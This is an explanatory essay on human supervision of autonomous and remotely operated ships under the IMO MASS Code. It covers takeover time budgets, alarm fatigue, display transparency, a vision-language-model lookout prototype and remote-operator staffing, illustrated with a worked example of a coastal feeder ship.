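A freeze-probe test measures situational awareness. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks the participants questions and compares their answers with the simulator's record. Mica Endsley developed the best-known version. The Code's definition of situational awareness has the same three parts as hers, and the questions can cover each of them. The experimenter could test perception by asking how many ships are within six miles, understanding by asking which of them is on a collision course, and projection by asking where that ship will be in five minutes. On an automated bridge, it is also worth asking who or what is steering, because a wrong answer reveals mode confusion before it causes an accident.

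Freezing the simulation also interrupts the work the test is meant to measure, and may prompt people to memorise details in case they are questioned again. An officer who can't recall a ship's speed might have found it on the display in two seconds. Freeze-probe scores are therefore best read alongside what people did.

### Testing at sea

The Code recommends simulations before a full-scale test but doesn't accept them as a substitute. Paragraph 9.12.2 says remote operators should take an active part in validation, in real scenarios, before the ship gets the necessary certificates, but it doesn't mention bridge officers. On the feeder, the officer supervises the navigation system and takes over from it, so a trial that involved only the ROC would leave out the person with the most to do.

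An Administration can issue provisional certificates so that a ship and its ROC can begin operating during the tests. The company first has to test the individual systems, obtain approval of the updated design documents and have any simulation results accepted. The certificates cover a limited period and area, and the ship should have extra safeguards, such as a different mode of operation from the final one.

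Those safeguards can distort the result. If the feeder sails with a second officer on the bridge who answers the radio and helps watch the traffic, the trial shows that two officers can do the work, but the company wants approval for one. The second officer should therefore act as a safety observer, stepping in only to prevent danger and recording every intervention. An approach that ended safely only because the observer spoke up is evidence against the proposed division.

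### Thirty trials without a failure

Suppose the owner runs 30 simulated emergencies and the officer takes over successfully every time. Luck could explain this result. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

To find the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence, the owner looks for the rate *p* at which 30 successes would have only a 5 per cent chance:

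(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

The highest failure rate consistent with the trial results is about 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, in this case 10 per cent. If the feeder needed 100 such takeovers a year, nine or ten could fail at that rate. To show at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the owner would need 299 trials without a failure.

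Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real operations. If six officers each do five runs, the owner has tested only six people, and the later runs may go better because the officers have practised. Thirty trials in calm weather are also weak evidence of how a takeover would go in fog at four in the morning.

Small trials are much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones. If a takeover fails 10 per cent of the time, 30 independent trials have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The owner can then find out what went wrong and change the division of tasks. The owner has to keep collecting data after final approval to learn about rarer failures.

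Later changes can also make the original tests out of date. If a change alters the concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code gives the example of a ROC that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second. The Administration may need to review its assumptions about the remote operators' work, even if the first ship's equipment has not changed.

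## How quickly can a person take back control?

A simulator can record how long an officer takes to respond to an alarm, but the owner also needs to know how long the officer can safely take. Under paragraphs 8.7.2 and 8.7.4 of the MASS Code, the people responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over, with "ample time" and sufficient information. Under the chapter on software, the time frame should minimise risk and disruption. The IMO did not define any of these requirements in seconds.

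Paragraph 16.5 covers override, or taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. The means of override should be simple to operate and independent of the system it controls, and it should let a person take control immediately. "Immediately" here refers to how quickly the switch transfers control. An officer can press a button in a second and still not know which way to turn, so even a ship with an excellent override could leave its officer far too little time to use it well.

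*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier draft that required people to be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The adopted clause instead requires override "from location(s) where control of navigation can be exercised". On a plain reading, a ROC that has lost its link isn't such a location, so if the ship has no crew aboard, there might for a while be nobody who can override the system, and the ship would depend on its fallback state.

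### From the alarm to the turn

Suppose the feeder is making 12 knots along the coast under its navigation system. Another ship comes round a headland two nautical miles ahead, heading straight for it at 15 knots. The system finds no turn that satisfies its safety limits and alerts the officer. The ships are closing at 27 knots, so the time until they meet is:

2 ÷ 27 × 3,600 ≈ 267 seconds

If the feeder needs 120 seconds to turn clear once its rudder moves, the officer has 147 seconds to take over and move the rudder. The table divides the takeover into stages, with invented times for an officer at the chart table when the alarm sounds.

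| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The officer hears the alarm and realises what it concerns | 10 |
| Reaching the controls | The officer walks over from the chart table | 10 |
| Understanding | The officer finds the other ship, checks the radar and sees that it is approaching head-on | 60 |
| Deciding | The officer chooses a turn and checks that there is enough water | 15 |
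| Acting | The officer overrides the system and puts the rudder over | 5 |
| Ship's response | The feeder turns clear | 120 |
| Total | | 220 |

This leaves 47 seconds to spare. The calculation assumes that the other ship does nothing, although the collision regulations require both ships in a head-on meeting to turn to starboard. But it includes no time for a second alarm, a radio call or a wrong first guess.

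Understanding is the longest of the officer's stages and the hardest to predict, because it depends on what the officer knew before the alarm. *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator experiment in which participants took a coastal trading vessel along set routes in the Baltic. They scored lower on a freeze-probe test of situation awareness when an autopilot was navigating than when they steered by hand, and lower under a high workload than under a low one. The effects were additive, so an officer who has been busy with other work while the system steered probably has the most to catch up on.

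A change of watch involves some of the same catching up, but the relieving officer normally gets a spoken account from a colleague and can look around before accepting responsibility. In *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz model an officer relieving an autonomous system instead. They want officers to remain available on board, with an advanced interface that helps them find everything they need to take over.

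### Rødseth's condition

Rødseth's 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's proceedings turns "ample time" into something a designer can check. Let *T* be the longest time the operator may take to respond, and let *L* be the time for which a new situation stays safe if nobody does anything. Then, for every situation that the ship could enter next and that only a person can handle:

*L* > *T*

In the head-on meeting, *L* is 147 seconds, because after that the feeder can no longer turn clear. *T* is also a deadline. If the operator hasn't acted by then, the system moves the ship into its fallback state. The owner could set *T* at 120 seconds, which would give the officer in the table enough time and leave the system 27 seconds to start a manoeuvre. With a much shorter deadline, the system might start a manoeuvre just as the officer was about to begin a different one.

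The condition is demanding because it covers "every situation". If a fast ferry came round the same headland at 35 knots, the two vessels would meet in 153 seconds, leaving the officer only 33 seconds. The feeder would still be within its envelope, which limits the number of nearby ships but not their speed. To meet the condition, the owner would have to keep autonomous navigation away from fast-ferry routes or find a way to detect ferries before they came into view.

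Rødseth uses the condition to separate "partial" from "constrained" autonomy, which can involve equally capable automation. Under partial autonomy, nobody has defined the limits of what the system can handle, so it can't warn the operator before reaching them. The operator has to judge how long it is safe to look away, and may have to intervene at very short notice. Rødseth therefore expects partial autonomy to reduce crew numbers no more than simpler automation does. Under constrained autonomy, the designers define the limits in advance and the system alerts the operator early enough to take over.

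Defining those limits may be difficult. Rødseth thought designers could specify the weather in which a system reliably identifies objects of a given size, and could limit collision avoidance by the number and distance of other ships, but he was less sure how easily this could be done in practice. He also thought constrained autonomy should make operators less likely to lose track of the situation, but he and his team had not tested this.

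The condition also depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. No choice of *T* would have helped the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, because they didn't know they needed to respond.

### How long do people take?

Researchers on automated cars call the time available to take back control a "time budget". They have studied it enough to support a systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). Experiments on ships are at a much earlier stage.

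Shyshova and colleagues published early experimental results for highly automated inland vessels in 2024. According to a summary by Christensen and colleagues, people may need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) note in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that studies reporting about 20 seconds assume the person is already in the control room. The feeder's officer is already there, so 20 seconds is a reasonable minimum for that job. Designing for 20 seconds would be unsafe, because a real encounter at night may involve several ships and an alarm that the officer only half understands.

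In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested how well people coped with different amounts of time to intervene. Their 32 participants, a mix of navigators and gamers, supervised one or three simulated vessels. After five or 30 minutes of passive monitoring, they had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, with or without a decision support system. Each participant intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected the event and handed over control; the second time, the participant had to spot the problem and take over.

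Participants performed worse when they had 20 seconds to take control rather than 60, when they had no decision support, and when they supervised three vessels. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The length of the monitoring period affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance.

The experiment is good evidence that time and decision support help, but it doesn't show that 60 seconds is enough. The five factors, with two settings each, make 32 combinations, with an average of one participant per combination. The short and long windows can be compared fairly across the whole group, but the results provide little evidence about any particular combination, such as three vessels with 20 seconds and no support. Everyone also did the handover before the takeover, so practice may have made the takeover easier.

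For a merchant ship, the two time windows correspond to an emergency at close quarters, such as the meeting with the fast ferry. The result on monitoring time is harder to apply because the longest monitoring period in the experiment was half an hour, while watches on the feeder last four hours.

Wróbel and colleagues treated an ordinary merchant ship as autonomous from its captain's point of view, since it sails without the captain's involvement until the officer of the watch calls for help. In an online survey, they asked 47 qualified master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. More experienced captains didn't report being any faster.

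The captains also recalled that in their most recent emergency call they needed 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 available. In their most stressful one, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. These averages leave at least five minutes to spare, but Rødseth's condition depends on the slowest response and the shortest time available. Some captains said they needed ten minutes in an emergency, and they would have arrived too late if they had only the 8.1 minutes available on average in the most stressful calls.

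A captain called from a cabin would take 2.9 minutes, or 174 seconds, to be ready to decide, which is 27 seconds too late for the head-on meeting. The comparison applies best to designs like the Japanese one described earlier, which leaves the bridge unmanned while the crew stay aboard, and less well to a ROC, where the operator would normally be sitting beside the controls.

The survey's figures may be too optimistic even for an unmanned bridge. The captains had a colleague to explain the problem in person, whereas on an unmanned bridge they would have only the alarms. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the handover from a colleague as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's messages and alarms that way. Wróbel and colleagues also suspect that officers called some captains too late in collision situations, which would explain why such experienced people found those situations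 so stressful.

These are estimates from memory by a small group of volunteers, and Wróbel and colleagues don't claim that the group represents captains in general. The answers can still help an owner plan better trials. For example, the captains mentioned fire when asked about their most stressful call, but not when listing the usual reasons for being called. An owner who based simulator scenarios only on the usual reasons might never test a takeover during a fire.

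### Passing control between ship and shore

A takeover by the feeder's remote operator has one more step, because control has to move from the bridge to the ROC. Paragraph 18.2.5 rules out control from two places at once. It also provides that the transfer should cause no loss of control and that the two control stations should be able to exchange and synchronise all necessary information. In one safe procedure, the ROC requests control, the bridge agrees, and the software moves control in a single step once both have confirmed. If either side fails to confirm, control stays where it is.

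However, this procedure would lock out the ROC if the officer had collapsed. Under the Code's chapter on alerts, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control when an emergency alarm is active. The owner could therefore add an exception under which a request from the ROC sounds an alarm on the bridge, and control moves ashore unless someone on the bridge refuses within 20 seconds. A shorter wait would save time but could take the steering away from an officer who was concentrating on a turn.

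Even with this exception, the ROC couldn't prevent a collision in the head-on meeting. In the owner's redesigned division of tasks, the remote operator hears the collision alarm only after nobody on the bridge has acknowledged it for a minute. Suppose the operator then needs 10 seconds to notice it, 60 to understand the situation, 15 to decide and 5 to act, and studies the radar while waiting for the bridge to reply. That makes 150 seconds, three more than are available, even with no extra time for calls to the bridge. The owner could shorten the first minute, but the ship would still need an automatic response that didn't depend on anyone ashore.

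When command, as distinct from control, passes to a ROC or between people in one, the new master should have time to become fully familiar with the ship before accepting responsibility. Two minutes would hardly be enough, so a company should plan changes of master for quiet parts of the voyage.

### Ways to gain time

The simplest way to help the officer is to raise the alarm earlier. The Code's examples include alerts both when a critical system is about to exceed its design domain and when it has done so. Hornig, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*, propose warning in stages. On the feeder, an early warning could bring the officer to the controls and a later one prompt a decision.

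Slowing down also helps. The table shows how many seconds the officer would have in a head-on meeting, again allowing 120 for the turn.

| Distance at the alert | Feeder at 12 knots | Feeder at 6 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 147 | 223 |
| 3 nautical miles | 280 | 394 |
| 4 nautical miles | 413 | 566 |
| 6 nautical miles | 680 | 909 |

An alert one mile earlier gives the officer 133 more seconds, while halving the feeder's speed at two miles gives only 76, because the other ship is still approaching at 15 knots. The true gain from slowing down would be even smaller, because a loaded ship takes time to lose speed and its rudder works less well at low speed, so the turn might take longer than 120 seconds. It makes more sense to slow down before a blind headland than after another ship has appeared.

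Earlier alerts have limits too. No system can warn about a ship it hasn't detected, and many ships six miles away will pass safely without anyone acting. If the feeder sounded an alarm for all of them, the officer might stop taking alarms seriously.

Another option is to let the system try to solve the problem by itself. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a procedure for remote supervision that gives the system a fixed period to compare possible routes or manoeuvres and recommend one for the operator to approve. In three of the four outcomes the operator has to steer manually, because the system finds no solution, the operator rejects its proposal, or only the operator has noticed the problem. The timing of the alarm therefore matters. If the feeder's system spent 40 seconds searching before it raised the alarm,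 the officer would have only 107 seconds left, whereas an earlier alarm would let the officer study the situation during the search.

An automatic fallback is most important when nobody ashore can take over. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, examined remote navigation on inland waterways and identified a total loss of the data connection as a critical risk. It concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback that can hold a safe position or track.

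In the head-on meeting, the feeder's fallback state of slowing to the lowest speed at which it can steer would delay the collision without preventing it. To avoid the other ship, the system would also have to turn, so it would have to choose a manoeuvre before the officer was ready.

### Choosing a manoeuvre with a vision-language model

Conventional collision-avoidance software works mainly with positions, speeds and the rules for giving way. It may treat a small boat flying a diver's flag like any other small boat, although the flag means that there are people in the water. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret images and answer questions about them in words, could recognise such hazards and choose a short, cautious manoeuvre until a person takes over. Their prototype, Semantic Lookout, works in three steps:

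1. A fast monitor checks the camera picture and raises an alert if the scene differs from what the vessel has met before.
2. Other software finds the open water in the picture and draws several short, numbered paths across it. The vision-language model picks one of these paths or chooses to hold position.
3. The vessel follows that choice until the operator takes over with a joystick, which always has priority.

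The model can't generate its own path or change the voyage plan. This restriction follows the Code, under which the navigation system should not use a modified plan without the master's approval.

Christensen and colleagues tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in less than ten seconds scored nearly as well on scene understanding as slower, more advanced ones. The researchers also asked people which manoeuvres were acceptable and which was best. The model's majority choice from three runs matched these judgements more often than did simple rules such as always holding position or always taking the path with the most room. In scenes with a fire, the model's choices moved the vessel further from the danger. In one run on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator's takeover.

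Ten seconds would be acceptable in the feeder's head-on meeting, because at 12 knots the ship travels about 62 metres in that time and the officer would still be getting to the controls. But the prototype is less ready for such a ship than this suggests, because it relies on a camera alone and fog or darkness could blind it. The simple rules it outperformed were also stand-ins for the collision-avoidance software a ship would carry. In many scenes the model's safest option was to hold position, which the test vessel could do with thrusters, but the feeder can't stop on the spot.

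A single successful run shows that the parts can work together, but not how often they would fail. Agreement with people's judgements is an indirect measure of safety, since people can also misjudge distances in a still picture. It would be more useful to compare officers who take over with the model's help with officers who take over without it. The manoeuvre might give the first group more time, but they would also have to work out why the ship was already turning.

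## What must an operator see and be alerted to?

Extra seconds help only if the operator can use them to find out what is happening. An officer on the bridge can look outside, listen, feel the deck move and phone the engine room. A remote operator receives only what the ship's sensors collect and the data link transmits, so the designers decide in advance much of what the operator can notice.

### What the navigator leaves behind

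In Mica Endsley's model, the three levels of situational awareness (perception, understanding and projection) build on one another. An operator who never sees another ship's light can't work out that the ship is on a collision course or predict where the two ships will meet. Even an operator who sees everything can misread the situation.

If the feeder's owner moved the navigator ashore, each lost source of information would do its most direct harm at a different level:

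| What the navigator had aboard | Level most affected | What a remote operator could miss | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| View from the window | Perception | A small boat without lights | Ordinary and night-vision cameras |
| Sound | Perception | A fog signal and its direction | Several microphones |
| Vibration | Understanding | A rope around the propeller, which explains a loss of speed | Sensors on the propeller shaft |
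| Motion | Understanding and projection | A gradual loss of stability | Motion sensors and stability software |
| Talk with the engine room | Projection | How long an overheating engine can keep running | A direct line to an engineer |

An operator watching through a camera may see less than a person looking out of the bridge window. Suppose a camera covers 90 degrees with a picture 1,920 pixels wide. At two nautical miles, each pixel covers about three metres, so a five-metre boat is less than two pixels across. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details of about one metre at that distance in good light. Zooming in recovers the detail but narrows the view, and the operator has to know where to point the camera.

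Instruments may monitor a ship's motion better than a person can. A ship rolls more slowly as it loses stability. If its metacentric height, a standard measure of how strongly it rights itself, falls by half, a 12-second roll lengthens to about 17 seconds. An experienced officer may feel the change, but an operator whose screen shows only the largest roll angle could miss it. Under chapter 19 of the MASS Code, a stability system should continuously assess the ship's stability, measure its motions and raise alerts when they exceed set limits.

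Under the IMO's Code, a remote control station should provide "sufficient and accurate data and information", but the Code doesn't list the views or sounds this includes. The IMO does expect operators to know the state of the data link. This matters because an operator looking at a frozen picture of an empty sea could think the sea is still clear. At 12 knots, the feeder travels 370 metres in a minute, so each camera picture should show how old it is.

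Bridge displays need to be adapted for use ashore. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2018 study by Man and colleagues in which people monitored six cargo ships remotely. Electronic charts, radar and camera pictures that had not been adapted reduced situational awareness, slowed decisions and made participants more likely to trust the automation without checking. Participants also had difficulty verifying what they saw. Watching six ships probably contributed to these problems, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from losing direct perception.

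### The alert rules in chapter 13

Alerts direct people's attention to things they might otherwise miss. Chapter 13 of the MASS Code builds on the IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), which covers the presentation and handling of alerts on ships' bridges. Bridge alerts have four priorities, shown here with examples from the feeder:

| Priority | Meaning | Example |
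|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or the ship; act at once | Fire in the engine room |
| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action to keep the ship safe | A ship ahead and no safe turn found |
| Warning | Not yet dangerous, but could become so | Seven ships nearby, with a limit of eight |
| Caution | Unusual and worth knowing about | Salt on one camera |

The MASS Code extends this approach to the ROC and to every system the ship and its ROC need. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert. If the feeder's satellite receiver failed, the receiver, autopilot, radar and chart display might each raise an alert, and the officer would have to work out that all four had the same cause. A better system would raise one alert that the ship has lost its satellite position and is steering by an estimated position. It should still show the details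 on request, in case one of the four devices has a separate fault.

Designers should also keep the total number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. If the feeder gave every fault the priority of an alarm, salt on a camera would sound as urgent as an imminent collision. But giving a fault too low a priority can be just as harmful. On the Royal Majesty, a fault signalled by a brief chirp led to the ship's grounding a day and a half later.

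An operator should be able to silence or acknowledge an alert only at the station responsible for the task. Other stations may display it for information. On the feeder, the officer on the bridge handles collision alarms, so the remote operator should be able to see them but not silence them on the bridge. Otherwise, he or she could stop the sound before the officer noticed it.

The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. Taken literally, this could badly disrupt the master's sleep. The owner could comply by fitting a cabin display that shows every alert silently and sounds only for emergencies and unacknowledged alarms. The Code already has a similar arrangement for fire alarms. If nobody acknowledges one, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship.

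A screen without alerts can mean that all is well or that the alert system has failed. The Code's examples therefore include alerts about the ROC itself, such as a power cut, a failed workstation or a software fault. A separate device should raise these alerts, because a computer that has crashed can't report its own failure.

### How often alarms sound now

Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, has measured how far working ships are from this ideal. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) surveyed 65 officers on 15 ships and analysed more than 40 million logged events from the machinery systems of 11 of them. The logs cover over 2,000 days, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). The researchers chose ships with good safety records because they expected any problems they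 found there to exist on ships with worse records too. They use "alarm" more loosely than the IMO does.

The researchers also counted alarms on the bridges of two cruise ships of the same design. The table shows two of the recordings, both made in calm seas and good visibility.

| Place and voyage | Duration | Alarms | Average per hour | Highest hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 352 | 22 | 56 |
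| Engine control room, same voyage | 15 h 49 min | 728 | 46 | 111 |
| Bridge, Strait of Gibraltar | 2 h 41 min | 163 | 61 | 74 |

If each alarm took ten seconds to read and acknowledge, alarms at the rate in the strait would take up about ten minutes of every hour. The feeder's officer has only two minutes to spare during an approach. A cruise ship has more equipment and more people on the bridge, so its figures don't transfer directly to a small containership. But the timing of the alarms is worrying on any ship, because bridge alarms were most frequent near departures, arrivals and traffic lanes, when the officers most needed to concentrate.

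Both ships complied with the IMO's bridge alert standard, which chapter 13 relies on, so compliance doesn't guarantee a manageable number of alarms. Shore industries use numerical targets as well, but Schliemann-Haug and colleagues point out that the maritime rules on alerts contain none.

The officers navigated the strait mainly by looking out of the windows and paid less attention to the radar and chart displays, which produced nearly all the alarms. When asked, the officers estimated that they had heard 50 to 70 alarms, less than half the true number. Paying less attention to the displays may have been a sensible way to cope on a clear night with little traffic, but a remote operator couldn't do the same, because the only view outside would be on another screen.

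A cruise ship captain described the same problem in a letter to the researchers. The ship's electronic chart system sounded its alarms on 12 displays, slightly out of time, at more than 85 decibels. During arrivals, an alarm about leaving the planned corridor went off every 10 or 15 seconds, sometimes more often, because the crew had to maintain a narrow corridor up to the pier. The helmsman could not always hear orders, although a single alert at one station would have given the crew the same information. In two weeks the bridge had 2,748 audible navigation alarms, or 196 a day.

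Machinery alarms are even more frequent on the largest ships. One cruise ship averaged 105 an hour, although its engineers estimated 22. Shore industries aim for no more than 30 an hour, and fewer than half of the 11 ships studied met that target, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR: Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Reduced* (2026). No ship met the target of at most ten alarms in any ten minutes. The lowest ten-minute peak was 21, on a tanker, and the highest was 4,691, on a cruise ship.

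These peaks occur when something has already gone wrong. Thirty-eight per cent of the engine-room officers and 19 per cent of the bridge officers said that during major faults and other demanding situations, they always had to accept alarms without time to read them.

### Where the nuisance alarms come from

A nuisance alarm is one that requires no useful action. Officers estimated that only 29 per cent of their ten most frequent alarms typically required them to act. During one cruise ship's departure, researchers observed 42 alarms, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them because they were repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in that time. Lloyd's Register explains that the observers missed some of the others because several sounded at once, and that earlier silencing had suppressed the rest.

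In the engine-room systems, an alarm that someone silenced but didn't acknowledge would not sound again if the same problem returned. A crew silencing an annoying alarm could therefore unintentionally lose the warning for a real fault. The UK's approval tests for bridge equipment, *Bridge alert management*, guard against this by checking that a remotely silenced alert sounds again within about 30 seconds unless somebody acknowledges it.

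A few faults cause a large share of the alarms. On average, ten alarms accounted for 39 per cent of a ship's total, though the share ranged from 12 to 90 per cent. One cruise ship's spa pool treatment plant and a related chemical dosing system produced almost 149,000 alarms in a year.

One of the researchers spent seven days on that ship with its engineers, tracing the ten most frequent alarms. They found that nearly every one came from equipment that was badly set up or adjusted. For example, two steam-plant valves were fitted the wrong way round, so their controllers worked in reverse and repeatedly set off temperature alarms. Another alarm stopped when the crew topped up a tank. The most frequent was a "heartbeat" alarm in the ballast water system, a type that normally shows whether two devices are still communicating. It went off 56,058 times in six months, or about 300 times a day.

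The team dealt with six of the ten during the visit. Those six had produced 101,925 alarms in the previous six months, about 21 per cent of the total. This figure covers alarms before the repairs, so it doesn't measure how much quieter the ship became afterwards, but it suggests that owners can make large improvements with ordinary engineering work.

The faults behind a ship's alarms are best repaired before the alarms are sent to a ROC. If the feeder's owner skipped those repairs for its machinery alarms, the remote operator would receive the same noise and couldn't walk down to look at the valve. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues warn that simply deleting an alarm or widening its limits could hide a real problem.

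More sensors need not mean more alarms. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe two pairs of similar manufacturing units, the newer pair with about 40 per cent more measuring and control points. Engineers had reviewed every proposed alarm on the newer units, which averaged about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. The older units had received little or no such review, and their alarm rates were several times higher.

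### Showing what the system intends, and why

Even perfect alerts wouldn't give an operator a full picture of the situation. If the feeder suddenly turned to starboard, the operator might get an alert about the turn but not know whether the system was avoiding a ship, following its route or reacting to a false radar echo. Transparency means showing people enough of a system's working to answer such questions. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) describes a framework by Chen with three kinds of information: what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. For a navigation system, this information should include what it has detected, because a ship following a logical plan can still hit a boat that its sensors missed.

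The Code calls for transparency in its design and software chapters. Much of the software provision is about staff understanding the technology and how its makers developed it, which a course or manual could cover. The provisions on control relate more directly to live displays, since operators should receive "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information". The navigation system should also make its analysis accessible "as necessary", but the IMO doesn't specify how much of that analysis an operator should see.

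Koen van de Merwe notes in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that remote supervision depends on the assumption that people can perceive and understand the information they receive about the ship. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers tested how the system's transparency and the complexity of the situation affected the navigators.

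van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the displays came about. Van de Merwe developed layers of information about the system's reasoning, applied them to realistic traffic situations and then evaluated the resulting designs. Transparency affected situational awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The thesis concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

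The workload result is encouraging, because designers might expect extra information to make the job feel harder. However, finding no effect among 34 people doesn't rule out a small one. Interpreting a display is also harder at four in the morning, when an alarm is sounding and the harbour authority is calling.

Reading takes time even if it doesn't feel like hard work. In the earlier head-on meeting, the feeder's officer needed 60 seconds to understand the situation after reaching the controls. Suppose the system offers either a 20-word explanation or a 160-word one, and the officer reads 240 words a minute:

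| Seconds needed | No explanation | 20 words | 160 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Checking and understanding | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 65 |

In this invented example, the long explanation gives the officer the best understanding but takes more time than it saves. The short one could read: "Head-on ship, two miles, closing at 27 knots. Any turn would breach the set distance from the shallows. Take control now." The long explanation would be more useful in open water, when the officer is reviewing a planned manoeuvre and has several minutes to question it.

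Too much explanation can also make people less critical. In simulator experiments by Madsen and colleagues, summarised by Saghafian and colleagues, nautical students and licensed navigators used a collision-avoidance system that showed its reasoning through labels, diagrams and simulations. The explanations improved participants' satisfaction and situational awareness, especially projection, but too much transparency sometimes led to passive decisions. Operators who see a detailed, confident explanation may assume that the system has already done the checking.

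People also need to know when the information behind a display is wrong. Saghafian and colleagues describe a survey of 69 Swedish pilots who use a portable device that predicts a ship's course in confined waters. The pilots valued the device and used it often, but had trouble detecting sensor errors and understanding how it worked. A predicted track can look smooth even when one of its inputs is faulty, so the display should also show which sensors it uses and how uncertain the prediction is.

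### One display concept for a ROC

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes a display built around the electronic chart. Its three main parts are indicators of collision risk, a heatmap of robustness (how well a plan holds up if conditions change) and a trace of the collision rules the system has applied.

Suppose the feeder is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is four nautical miles to the east and three to the north, heading west at 15 knots. The risk indicators give the closest distance at which the ships will pass and the time until then, if neither changes course or speed. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to the feeder and **v** its relative velocity. The time to the closest point is:

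*t* = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ (**v** · **v**) = (4 × 15 + 3 × 12) ÷ (15² + 12²) ≈ 0.26 hours

The ships will therefore be closest in about 16 minutes, when the distance between them, the length of **r** + *t***v**, will be 0.16 nautical miles, or 290 metres. The operator could see this on the chart as a coloured mark where the two tracks come together, instead of reading a table of numbers.

A single figure can look more certain than it is. The closest distance changes greatly if the estimate of the other ship's speed is wrong by just one knot:

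| Other ship's speed | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| 14 knots | 600 metres |
| 15 knots | 290 metres |
| 16 knots | 0 metres |

A robustness heatmap could colour areas of the chart by how safe a manoeuvre would remain if such estimates were wrong. An operator could then choose a larger turn that works at all three speeds over a smaller one that works only at the expected speed.

The rule trace would show the steps behind the proposed turn: the other ship is crossing from starboard, the feeder must therefore give way, and it should do so by turning to starboard and passing behind. If the system had mistaken the crossing for an overtaking, the operator could spot the error at the first step without checking the rest.

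The same review proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to the operator's condition. Software would estimate how busy the operator is and decide what to explain and when. This could prevent a long explanation from appearing during a takeover, but the estimate might be wrong, and a screen that rearranges itself in an emergency could confuse the operator. A safer version would keep the chart and main indicators in fixed positions and change only the supporting detail.

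Research supports some of these ideas separately. Madsen and colleagues tested explanations of collision avoidance in a simulator, and van de Merwe tested layers of reasoning with navigators. The complete adaptive display is a proposal based on a review of existing studies. Separate tests of its parts can't show how well they would work together through a long watch or over a poor data link. Direct evidence on ship displays is scarce. Saghafian and colleagues read 26 papers in full and found only eight that reported empirical maritime research on human factors or human-centred design.

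A useful trial would give some operators the full display and others an ordinary radar and chart, then freeze the screens and ask both groups what each ship was doing, why, and what would happen next. Some runs should include a blocked camera or a convincing explanation based on a false radar echo. An operator who accepts the system's plan in those runs may have understood the explanation but still failed to supervise the ship.

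## How many ships can one operator watch?

Most of the displays and alerts described so far would serve an operator looking after one ship. Companies want each operator to look after several, because moving a watch ashore may otherwise save almost no labour.

Staffing a post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. If an employee ashore works 1,600 hours after holidays, sickness and training, the post needs about 5.5 people. The feeder's owner employs six mates, three at sea and three on leave. If all of them could be replaced, giving each ship its own remote operator would save half a job. If each operator watched three ships, the owner would need 1.8 people per ship. Recruitment is another motive. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* argues that the need for skilled people, together with higher operating costs, will push conventional shipping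 towards autonomy.

The safety objection is that a second ship may need help while the operator is busy with the first, even if the operator's average workload is low. In the head-on meeting described earlier, the officer had 147 seconds to act. If the feeder had no officer aboard and its remote operator had just started a four-minute job on another ship, the operator would be free 93 seconds too late.

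### What the Code asks of a ROC with several ships

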